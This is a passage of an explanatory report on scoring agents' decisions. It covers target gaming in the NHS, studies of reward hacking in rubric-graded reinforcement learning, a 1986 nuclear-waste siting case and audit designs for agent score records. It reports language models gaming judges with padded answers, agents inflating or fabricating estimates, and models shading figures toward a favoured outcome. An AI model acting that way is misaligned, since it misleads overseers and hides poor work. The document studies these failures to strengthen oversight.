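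Patients in England had put up with long waits for about 40 years before the targets. Waits then fell "sharply and steadily", according to Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an account of Gwyn Bevan's research by LSE, Bevan's university. Bevan had written about the gaming of these targets, but *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) argues that they brought real improvements in care. The rest of the United Kingdom had very similar health services but did not combine published ratings with sanctions, which allows a comparison that Bevan and Hood call a natural experiment.

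Shorter waits don't show what happened to care that nobody measured. One target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments further ahead. At those practices, a patient couldn't book a visit for the following week, although the recorded waits were short.

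A pass mark can also reward the wrong organisation. Suppose hospitals must treat everyone within 12 months. Hospital X treats 95 of its 100 patients in two months and the other five in 13, while hospital Y treats all 100 in 11 and a half months. Only hospital Y meets the target, though hospital X's average wait is about nine months shorter. The target also gives hospitals well inside the limit no reason to keep their waits short. Bevan and Hood call the resulting crowding toward the target a threshold effect.

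If controllers base each year's target on the previous year's result, managers hold back to avoid a harder target. Soviet factory directors learned to exceed their plans only slightly because of this "ratchet effect". An overseer who lowered the downtime limit to whatever an agent last achieved would give the agent a similar reason to work slowly.

When reported results meet a target, Bevan and Hood point out, the people in charge can't distinguish between four outcomes. For a database move that the agent records as 20 minutes of downtime, they would look like this:

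| Outcome | What happened in the database move |
|---|---|
| Everything is as the overseer would wish | The service was down for 20 minutes and nothing else suffered |
| Something unmeasured got worse | The service was down for 20 minutes because the agent skipped a security check |
| The result meets the target but defeats its purpose | The service came back after 20 minutes but was too slow to use |
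| The agent missed the target and concealed it | The service was down for an hour |

A separate monitoring service would expose the false figure in the last row. It would catch the slow service only if it also measured speed, and it would miss the skipped security check.

Bevan and Hood also warn that honest managers may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start gaming the targets too. Training a language model on scores can change its behaviour in a similar way, even if no one intends it.

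### When the judge gives credit too easily

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Where no exact answer exists, as in medical advice, developers often have a model judge check each answer against a list of weighted criteria (a rubric). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual reward as a weighted sum, the same rule a score record uses.

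Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether models earn such rewards honestly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on medical and science questions, with a single model judge giving the rewards. Three stronger models then checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated:

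wrongly credited share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three models reject four of them, the share is 40%. The researchers ran the training once with a weak judge and once with a strong one.

| Training judge | Wrongly credited share, medicine | Wrongly credited share, science |
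|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the late progress in medicine under the weak judge was progress at satisfying the judge. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern. The three stronger models are an imperfect standard because they may share mistakes, but a separate medical test supports the result. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score on that test at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

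The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types of roughly equal size. Suppose a criterion for the database move requires a tested backup and a named person to restore it. A judge might give credit because the plan includes the backup, even though it names nobody. It might count the backup as tested because a careful engineer would have tested it. Or it might accept a general discussion of data safety. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same types and in almost the same proportions.

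### When the criteria leave something out

Using a better judge doesn't enforce requirements that the criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare medical answers from the untrained model and the model trained under the strong judge. They picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but picked the untrained model's on 78.4% when given none.

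On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The criteria help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and included more false claims.

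The researchers present this as a correlation, and they trained only one model for each combination of subject and judge. But a score record could easily have the same imbalance. If plans are scored on whether they include a backup, a rollback procedure and a notice to customers, an agent can score well by including all three, even if its plan also has an unnecessary step that might corrupt the data.

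### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up the scores on individual criteria causes much of the harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

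Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. In another case, its advice to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

The additive reward allows this through compensation:

reward = (weight 1 × verdict 1 + weight 2 × verdict 2 + …) / sum of the positive weights

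Each verdict is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion applies and 0 if not. A criterion for undesirable behaviour has a negative weight, and code keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each criterion has a fixed weight however hard it is to meet, so a model can skip a difficult decision about urgency and make up the points with a few easy reminders.

The researchers showed this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An overseer could test a scoring rule for plans the same way before any agent uses it.

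Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups, each of which counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group score = result 1 × result 2 × …

group weight = sum of the sizes of the weights in the group

reward = sum of (group weight × group score) / sum of the group weights

Each result is 1 if the answer meets a requirement or avoids a forbidden behaviour, and 0 otherwise. The results in a group are multiplied, so a single 0 makes the whole group score 0. ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

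An invented checklist for the database move shows the difference. Three data safety criteria have a weight of 2 each: a backup, a test of that backup and a rollback procedure. Three communication criteria have a weight of 1 each: a notice to customers, a start time and a contact person. Plan P meets all the data safety criteria and none of the communication criteria. Plan Q meets every criterion except the backup test.

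| Plan | Additive reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6 / 9 = 0.67 | 6 / 9 = 0.67 |
| Q | 7 / 9 = 0.78 | 3 / 9 = 0.33 |

Grouping puts plan P ahead because plan Q, which doesn't test its backup, no longer earns anything for its backup and rollback procedure. Grouping also changes which improvements raise the score. Under the additive rule, testing the backup always adds 2/9. Under the grouped rule, it adds 6/9 if the plan already has a backup and a rollback procedure, and nothing otherwise.

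A plan can still make up for points lost in one group with points earned in another. If the checklist had one more group worth 4 points and only plan Q satisfied it, plan Q would lead again, 7/13 to 6/13.

### What grouping recovered

The researchers compared several ways of turning criteria into a reward for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
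| Additive reward | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Additive reward, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, or 38%, and coverage rose as well. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing, so length alone did not cause the fall. Changing the weights didn't help either. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

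Partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the results don't show that a group has to be all or nothing. A single score for the whole list also did about as well. None of these versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. This is consistent with the advice to score criteria separately to reduce halo, because an overseer can collect separate scores without letting a high one make up for a low one.

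More than 60% of the loss remained. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, because adding material to satisfy another group of criteria still raised the score. Two models that judged the answers without seeing any criteria disagreed about whether ProRubric's were better than the untrained model's. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to missing criteria, and both explanations may be right. ProRubric's appropriateness was 2.3 points lower without the failure clauses, which add requirements the original lists lacked.

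The harm also depended on the subject. Under the additive reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue on a smaller set of questions, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Compensation does most damage where one decision matters more than everything else in the answer, as it also does when moving a database could destroy the data. Model judges, not doctors, produced all these scores.

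### Changing the criteria during training

Shan and Shao describe this kind of gaming as overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to one fixed list. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent it by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. The reward becomes:

reward = weight of the selected criteria that the answer meets / weight of all the selected criteria

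All the answers to a question are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only when that criterion is selected.

With all the criteria included, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout, which left out about half of the criteria, raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

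Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. The benefit varied with model size, and leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones also did worse, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to game.

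Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward a tidy layout and code drops each independently with a probability of one half, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Treating them as a pair means both are dropped half the time, and this worked better in training.

It makes more sense for an overseer choosing a real plan to use every criterion and select at random which estimates to verify. The overseer shouldn't drop criteria at random, as in dropout, because that would sometimes mean ignoring recoverability.

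### The case for a veto, and its costs

In the database example, good scores on cost and downtime can compensate for unacceptably poor recoverability. A free plan with no downtime would beat plan A by 0.814 to 0.809 even if it left only 69% of the records recoverable. With a million customer records, that plan would lose 310,000 of them if the move failed. A higher weight on recoverability reduces the loss that other scores can offset, but never to zero.

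A veto can rule out a plan regardless of its total score. For example, a minimum of 98% recoverability would rule out plan B even if it cost nothing and caused no downtime, which would bring its total to 0.982.

The drawback of the veto is that a small difference near the limit can decide whether a plan passes. A plan that leaves 97.9% of the records recoverable fails and one that leaves 98.0% passes, a difference of 1,000 customers in a million. If the first plan is free and instant and the second takes the service down for two hours and costs $1,000, many overseers would prefer the first. The veto is also applied as if the agent's estimates were exact, although few agents could reliably tell 97.9% from 98.0% before the move.

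The position of the limit can be arbitrary too, and it determines the choice:

| Minimum recoverability | Plan chosen |
|---|---|
| 97% or lower | B |
| Above 97%, up to 99% | A |
| Above 99% | Neither |

Sometimes a law or contract sets the number. Otherwise, an overseer who picks 98% because it sounds strict has chosen between plans A and B without comparing them.

A veto also increases the reward for a small lie. Under the additive rule, raising plan B's recoverability from 97% to 98% adds only 0.006 to its total. With the veto, the same change turns plan B from a rejected plan into the winner, with a total of 0.916. An overseer should therefore expect estimates to cluster just above the limit, as hospital waits do just inside a target, and check those estimates first.

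Too many vetoes make a record uninformative. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets they compared, so the model could learn nothing from those sets. A long list of vetoes could similarly reject every plan an agent proposes and give the overseer no guidance on which to improve.

One compromise is to veto a plan only when no saving could justify its losses, and to send near misses to a person. If plans below 95% were vetoed and those between 95% and 98% were referred, plan B would go to a reviewer. A steep penalty below 98% would avoid an abrupt cutoff, but a large enough saving could still outweigh the penalty.

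### Records that nobody rewards

The training results depend on a feedback loop. Each ProRubric run produced about 154,000 answers (300 steps, 64 questions per step and eight answers per question), and a judge's scores for those answers were used to update the model. There is no such loop when an agent's records are logged but never affect training, so the fall in appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 does not predict what would happen in that case. The experiments also used small models, and their judges assessed only text, whereas an overseer can later measure outcomes such as how long a database was down.

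A high score can still pay off in other ways, depending on how people use the record:

| Use of the record | What a high score brings | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stored and rarely read | Very little | None of these cases |
| A reviewer approves plans because of it | The agent's preferred plan goes ahead | Doing Business and the hospital targets |
| Code picks the highest total | The plan wins automatically | The arithmetic of selection |
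| Developers train on it | Training reinforces whatever raised the score | The experiments on weighted criteria |

Choosing the plan with the highest score can inflate scores even when the agent isn't gaming them. Suppose ten plans all deserve a total of 0.80, and the agent's honest errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and +0.05. Code that picks the highest total will usually pick a plan the agent has overrated, and the winning total will average about 0.84. The more plans the agent lists, the more the winning total is likely to exceed what the plan deserves.

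An agent may also adjust its scores just because it understands what they are for. The Doing Business staff knew which result their leaders wanted without being trained to. In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, some language models revised estimates until the estimates benefited a good cause, though nobody was rewarding them for it.

Habits from earlier training could also inflate scores. An agent trained on weighted criteria may have learned to mention everything a judge might credit, and could write its plans the same way even when the scores are only recorded and not used to reward it. None of these studies tested whether the habit carries over to plans written for scoring.

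A log can also become training data. If a developer trains an agent on which plans reviewers approved, and the reviewers relied on the scores, the agent will learn to produce scores that win approval. To keep the scores out of training, the developer would have to leave out those approvals too.

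## Has a published scoring record helped outsiders check a decision?

Critics can sometimes use an organisation's own scores to challenge its decisions. In May 1986 the US Department of Energy published a detailed comparison of five possible sites for a nuclear waste repository. That same month it recommended three of them for further study, including the one that had ranked last. Larichev and Olson, in *High Level Waste Repository Selection*, call the comparison probably the best-known study that weighs several criteria.

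The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three to the president for "characterization", which meant digging shafts to the depth of the planned repository and testing the rock. The department expected this to cost more than $500 million per site.

### How the department scored the sites

The Department of Energy had already ranked the sites in draft assessments of December 1984. Reviewers objected that two of its three ranking methods had no firm theoretical basis and that the third did not follow the procedures decision analysts recommend. The department responded with a more formal method, based on a weighted sum, in *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985). It published this method nine months before the results, though without the final criteria or weights.

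The Department of Energy (1986) derived its criteria from official siting guidelines. Two covered radioactive releases after the repository closed, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the following 90,000. Fourteen covered the period before closure. Of these, eight concerned the health and safety of workers and the public, three the environment, one the local economy and community, and two cost.

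Six panels of technical specialists estimated how each site would perform and, for the period after closure, the probability of disruptive events such as movement of a large fault. Four senior managers made the value judgements. The managers did not see the formal estimates for the sites, and the specialists did not see the managers' trade-offs, until the analysts had combined the two. An appendix named the participants and gave their qualifications.

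Decision analysts set the weights by asking the managers many detailed questions about trade-offs. According to the method paper, asking directly how important each objective was would probably produce inaccurate weights. On the resulting scale from 0 to 100 for the period before closure, one point equaled $200 million in repository costs or 50 expected deaths among the public. The managers had therefore valued preventing one such death at $4 million, and anyone who disagreed could substitute another figure.

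On the scale for the period after closure, 0 stood for just meeting the federal limit on releases and 100 for the lowest possible impact. The two results then went into one total:

total = (weight before closure × utility before closure) + (weight after closure × utility after closure)

The two weights add up to 1. The department calculated the totals for every possible pair and worked out the trade-off each pair implied. Equal weights, for example, meant accepting 3.8 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

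### Hanford in last place

The published rankings, with 1 as the best, were:

| Site | Rock | Safety after closure | Health and safety before closure | Environment and local economy | Cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff (compacted volcanic ash) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
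| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Under the department's main estimates, Hanford had the lowest utility both before and after closure, so it ranked last no matter how the two periods were weighted.

Cost largely determined the overall ranking. The cheapest and most expensive sites differed by $4.38 billion, or about 22 points at $200 million a point. The five sites' post-closure utilities ranged from 99.76 to 99.99, a difference of only 0.23 points. Hanford's expected releases were 20 times those of the best site but only 0.2% of the federal limit, and the managers had judged that differences so far below the limit hardly mattered.

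Cost dominated even though the siting guidelines put it in the least important group of criteria. The department reasonably explained that earlier screening had removed sites that did poorly on safety or the environment but not expensive ones, so the remaining sites differed mainly in cost.

The analysts tested how far the ranking depended on their assumptions by changing the estimates, the weights and the set of criteria:

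| Criteria included | Weight after closure | Top three sites |
|---|---|---|
| All | Up to 0.99 | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
| All except cost | Below about 0.57 | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford |
| All except cost | Above about 0.57 | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome |
| Health and safety only | Any | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

The result in the first row also assumes that the sites perform at least as well after closure as the main estimates predict. Under pessimistic estimates, Yucca Mountain lost first place at a weight of about 0.21 and dropped out of the top three at about 0.35.

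### The case for a set of three

The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) named Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. Part of the justification was that the best set of sites to investigate need not contain the three best individual sites. The Act also required the secretary to recommend sites in different kinds of rock as far as practicable.

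This is a good argument in principle. Suppose each kind of rock has an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would rule out every site in it. With one tuff site and two salt sites, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With one site each in tuff, salt and basalt, it falls to 0.1%. Totals for single sites can't reflect this benefit, an omission acknowledged in the analysis.

The argument explains the choice of Hanford better than the choice of Deaf Smith. Yucca Mountain was the only tuff site and Hanford the only basalt site, so a rule of one site per rock type would include both, whatever their scores. The third site would be in salt, and the highest-ranked salt site was Richton Dome, not Deaf Smith.

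By the secretary's account, diversity did not determine the recommendation either. The secretary first set cost aside, which produced the three chosen sites, and then considered diversity, which did not change them. According to the foreword to the scoring analysis, a separate report examined the advantages of different combinations of sites. The recommendation discusses the value of diversity in general terms but does not score any set of three sites against another.

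### The case for ignoring cost

The department had reasonable grounds for giving cost less influence. The cost estimates were preliminary, and studying Hanford would cost about as much as studying any other site. The department also said it would consider building at a more expensive site only if the investigation showed the extra cost was justified.

But when cost was left out of the scoring, Hanford was in the top three only if the weight on the period after closure was below about 0.57. The recommendation did not mention this condition or give a weight. The siting guidelines required the department to give that period primary significance, so a reader might conclude that the weight had to be higher than 0.57.

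That conclusion is premature, because the weights also depend on the scales. According to the department's table of implied trade-offs, a weight of 0.57 means accepting roughly five cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Someone who valued all deaths equally would use a weight of about 0.21, which keeps Hanford in the top three. The department could have defended its choice this way, but only by saying how many earlier deaths it would accept to prevent a later one.

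Removing cost also gave more influence to the environment and the local economy, the only group of criteria on which Hanford did well. Without cost, the ranking for the period before closure is the same as the ranking on that group alone. Hanford was last in both safety columns, so its rise was not due to better safety.

The department's comparison of Deaf Smith and Richton Dome was less convincing. It conceded that the two sites performed similarly, then counted how they ranked under various combinations of criteria. Deaf Smith was usually in the top three, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth. The department treated that variation as a weakness, though Hanford's range was wider, from first to fifth. The result also depended on which combinations the department included, and it chose them after seeing the scores.

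### What critics did with the record

The secretary announced the three sites on 28 May 1986, after the president had approved them. According to The Radioactive Exchange's trade newsletter report *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), the same three had led the draft ranking of 1984. This is weak evidence that the result was fixed in advance, because a rule of one site per rock type leaves only three possible sets. Critics could still reasonably suspect that the new method had been for show.

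Nevada filed five suits on the day of the announcement and Texas sued the next day, mostly over legal and procedural questions. Washington State planned a challenge that relied directly on the scores. Terry Husseman, who directed the state's nuclear waste programs, complained that the department had developed a method, brought in outside experts to review it and then ignored it.

Those experts were the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management. The Department of Energy's *DOE Receives Nuclear Waste Comments from National Academy of Sciences*, a press release issued before the decision, presented their review as an endorsement. The attached letter praised the method and reported no sign of bias, but the board had not reviewed the underlying data or how the department applied the scoring and trade-off procedures. The board had also advised the department twice in writing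 to include independent experts in the scoring, and it warned that their absence could raise concerns about bias.

Criticism of the substance followed over the next seven months. The Washington State Nuclear Waste Board (1987) included a chronology in its papers, from the state's report to Congress:

| Date in 1986 | Critic | Criticism, as the state summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Detlof von Winterfeldt, a decision analyst who had advised the academy's board | Serious concerns about the department's value judgements |
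| October | Congressional subcommittees | The department had distorted and disregarded its own analysis to support Hanford |
| November | Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst who had been a consultant to the department | Hanford's slight environmental and social advantages did not make up for its higher costs and greater health effects |
| December | ECO Northwest, the state's consultant | The recommendation failed to document its assumptions or conclusions |

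Washington wrote this summary as an interested party, since it was fighting the decision in court. It also treated Hanford's last place as decisive, which overlooks the argument for a diverse set.

In *A Review of the High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, independent reviewers Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) judged the scoring of the five sites well done, although they questioned some of the probabilities, two important scales and some of the trade-offs. But they found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". Because the department had published the scoring and the recommendation in separate documents, reviewers could accept most of the scoring and still reject the recommendation.

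In *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository*, Keeney (1987) made the comparison that the department had left out and estimated that another set of three sites was better than the chosen one by the equivalent of $100–400 million. Studying the sites one after another, rather than all at once, could save the equivalent of $1.7–2.0 billion, mainly because the estimated cost of investigating a site had risen to $1 billion. These figures undercut the department's main defence, since its chosen set was not the best even when Keeney compared whole sets. But Keeney also called for a fuller analysis of the chance that an investigation would disqualify a site, which is the risk that diversity protects against.

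Keeney was not really an outsider, since he co-wrote the journal account of the original scoring, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987). The strongest criticism of the decision therefore came partly from someone who already knew the analysis well and did not have to work it out from the published record.

*Nuclear Waste* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, included Washington State's claim that the choice contradicted the method, along with many other complaints from states and Native American tribes, but did not assess whether the complaints were valid. States had asked to see the material the academy's board was reviewing and to attend its meetings, but the department refused. GAO recommended giving states and tribes a larger role in the department's working groups and using independent advisers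 to monitor the program.

### A decision announced without scores

On the day it named the three sites, the department also announced that it was indefinitely postponing the search for a second repository, which it had been planning in other states. It released no analysis for this decision, so the postponement can be roughly compared with the choice of the three sites.

The secretary cited lower forecasts of nuclear waste and denied any political motive. Critics could point out that the department had recently told Congress a second repository was needed, and that the postponement came in an election year. But they had no published criteria or estimates of the alternatives to examine. Congressman Edward Markey promised an investigation, and the department later handed over internal documents. According to The Radioactive Exchange (1986), these showed that staff were well aware of the political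 consequences.

For the first repository, anyone could see from the published scores that Hanford had come last, and calculate what it would take to move it up the ranking. For the second, critics needed internal documents to get much beyond the official explanation. The comparison is imperfect because cancelling a search is a different kind of decision from choosing sites. The internal documents also revealed concern about an election, which a score record might never have contained because officials are unlikely to list such a concern as a criterion.

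### What happened in 1987

The scores could be no better than the information the specialists used. In 1987 members of Congress learned that tests in the early 1970s had found radioactive iodine in wells across the river from Hanford, which outsiders could not have discovered by recalculating the published totals. The members feared that deep groundwater at the site might be connected to the surface, which could make it unsuitable for a repository. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1988) examined why the department had not released information about iodine beneath Hanford before August 1987 and how it might have affected the choice of site.

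In December 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, which ended the work at Hanford and Deaf Smith. Yucca Mountain had ranked first in the published analysis, and dropping the other two sites avoided most of the cost of investigating three. But the scoring record may have had little influence on the decision. Congress had other reasons to narrow the search, including the rising cost and fierce opposition in all three states, and it chose Yucca Mountain without another round of scoring.

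### How much of this would carry over to an agent

The 1986 case shows that a score record can expose a weak justification. In its nine-page prose recommendation, the department admitted that Hanford had come fifth and that cost was the reason, which anyone could have looked up in the analysis. The department did not mention that Hanford's place in the top three depended on a weight below about 0.57, and a reader with only the prose could not have discovered this.

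No record could have settled some of the disagreement. The published trade-offs let critics see that the managers had valued preventing a death at $4 million, but not whether that figure was right. The scores also could not show whether officials sincerely doubted the cost estimates or wanted Hanford for some other reason.

The critics also had advantages that the reviewer of an agent's log would usually lack:

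| The repository decision | An agent's log |
|---|---|
| Named specialists estimated performance, and managers separately made the value judgements | One model often does both, and its answers to questions about its scores are further self-reports |
| The department published the criteria, estimates, trade-offs and sensitivity tests | The overseer may be the only reader, and the log may leave out the estimates behind the scores |
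| States had federal funding, their own consultants and a strong reason to look for mistakes | A reviewer may have hundreds of records to read and little at stake in any one of them |
| Critics worked on the documents for months | The agent may act within seconds |

Even these critics struggled with the volume of material. The draft assessments ran to about 10,000 pages, and the department had allowed 90 days for comments. Most of the affected states and all the tribes asked for more time. A database move would produce a far shorter record, but the reviewer might have only a minute to read it.

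The critics saw the scores only after the president had approved the sites, but the long delay before construction also gave them time to contest the choice before anyone buried waste at Hanford. If an agent chooses the direct switch and loses 30,000 customer records, a reviewer who finds the flaw in its scoring a week later is too late to prevent the loss and can only help prevent future mistakes.

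## What can a reviewer do with a score record?

Critics could test the 1986 decision on a nuclear waste repository because the published analysis gave the estimates, scales and trade-offs behind the totals. Someone reviewing an agent's plan has less time, but a program can do most of the arithmetic in seconds if the score record includes the same details.

### What the record must contain

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, propose a simple test for the records of agents that trade on financial markets. From the records alone, a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the agent's tool calls and any human intervention. None of the studies in their survey recorded everything this takes. For a score record, passing a similar test would require at least these items:

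| Item | What a reviewer can check | Example from the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each entry, from a clock the agent can't set | Whether the scores came before the choice | Scores at 14:02, choice at 14:05 |
| Every plan the agent considered | Whether it dropped a good plan early | Plans A and B, plus any it rejected before scoring |
| End points of each scale | What a score of 0 or 1 means | 120 minutes of downtime scores 0 |
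| Estimate behind each score, with its source | Whether the number comes from a measurement or a guess | 20 minutes, from a rehearsal on a test server |
| Who set each weight, and when | Whether someone could have fitted the weights to a favourite plan | The overseer, before the agent listed any plans |
| Version of the model and its instructions | Whether a rerun uses the same system | The version number and the full prompt |
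| Links to the actions that followed | Whether the agent carried out the plan it scored | The commands that moved the data |

People easily miss a guess when nothing marks it as one. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology firm supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants in those runs noticed. A source column could have exposed the guess if it linked to the web page or tool output rather than relying on the agent to label its own guesses.

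Ren and colleagues also rank evidence as a financial auditor would. They put the agent's own account lowest, internal logs next, and confirmation from an outside party highest. In their invented example, the agent's books list 3,000 shares but the broker's statement lists 2,800. By this ranking, an agent's made-up downtime estimate is weak evidence even in a complete record, and a figure from a separate monitoring service is much stronger.

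### Append-only storage

A record is little use to a reviewer if someone can alter it after a failure. With append-only storage, software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. If the agent later decides that plan B, the direct switch, will take 45 minutes instead of 20, it adds a correction, and both figures stay visible. The World Bank's *Doing Business* data lacked this protection.

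The design in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* adds the rules that only the supervising agent writes to the log and that each decision it makes about a proposal produces exactly one entry. If the entries are also numbered consecutively, a reviewer can see when one is missing. For a score record, only ordinary code outside the agent's control should write entries, because an agent that keeps its own record could wait to write an entry until it knew how the job had gone.

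An administrator with access to the disk could still replace the whole file. A common safeguard is to store in each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Someone outside the organisation has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint, because the administrator could otherwise recalculate them all.

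The entries can still be false. The proof in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* covers the faithful recording of decisions, but not the recording of outside facts, which the surrounding software handles. Append-only storage will preserve an estimate of 20 minutes whether or not it is true.

### An audit of the database record

Suppose the agent has carried out plan B and a reviewer is checking the record. The reviewer first recomputes the totals from the estimates in minutes, dollars and percentages, because the conversion to scores could contain an error. The results match the record, with 0.809 for plan A (the staged copy) and 0.910 for plan B. This check is worthwhile because a model in the DecisionFlow experiments chose the option with the lower total.

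Next, the reviewer works out how much the recoverability weight would have to rise for plan A to win. The other two weights stay in the same proportion to each other, so downtime gets 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 of the remaining weight and cost gets 0.375.

plan A's lead on recoverability = 0.990 − 0.970 = 0.020

plan B's lead on the other two = (0.625 × 0.333) + (0.375 × 0.200) = 0.283

The plans tie at the weight w for which the two leads cancel out:

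w × 0.020 = (1 − w) × 0.283

w = 0.283 / (0.283 + 0.020) = 0.934

The gap between 0.60 and 0.934 depends on the recoverability scale, so it doesn't show that only an extreme view of data safety could change the result. If the scale ran from 90% to 100%, plan A's lead would be 0.200 and the tie would come at 0.586.

A more useful figure is the trade-off at the tie, which is the same on both scales. There, one percentage point of recoverability offsets about 27 minutes of downtime. The reviewer can ask the overseer whether they would accept an extra 27 minutes of downtime to protect another 10,000 customers' records. An overseer who would accept more than 27 minutes should have preferred plan A, assuming they agree that a minute of downtime is worth about $14, as in the present weights.

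A reviewer can check estimates the same way. Plan B has the highest total unless its downtime passes 69 minutes, so the forecast of 20 minutes would have to be more than 49 minutes too low to change the choice. If the monitoring service recorded 52 minutes, plan B's total would fall to 0.844, which is still higher than plan A's, and the choice would stay the same despite the bad forecast.

One bad forecast could be bad luck, but if actual downtime averages twice the forecast over 30 moves, the overseer has good reason to double the agent's next estimate. These comparisons cover only the plans that went ahead, so nobody learns whether plan A would have taken 60 minutes.

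Recoverability is harder to check than downtime. The 97% figure applies only if the move fails, and most moves succeed. Recoverability, the criterion with the largest weight, could therefore go untested for years while the reviewer collects good data on downtime. The overseer could test it directly by restoring the backup to a spare machine and counting the records.

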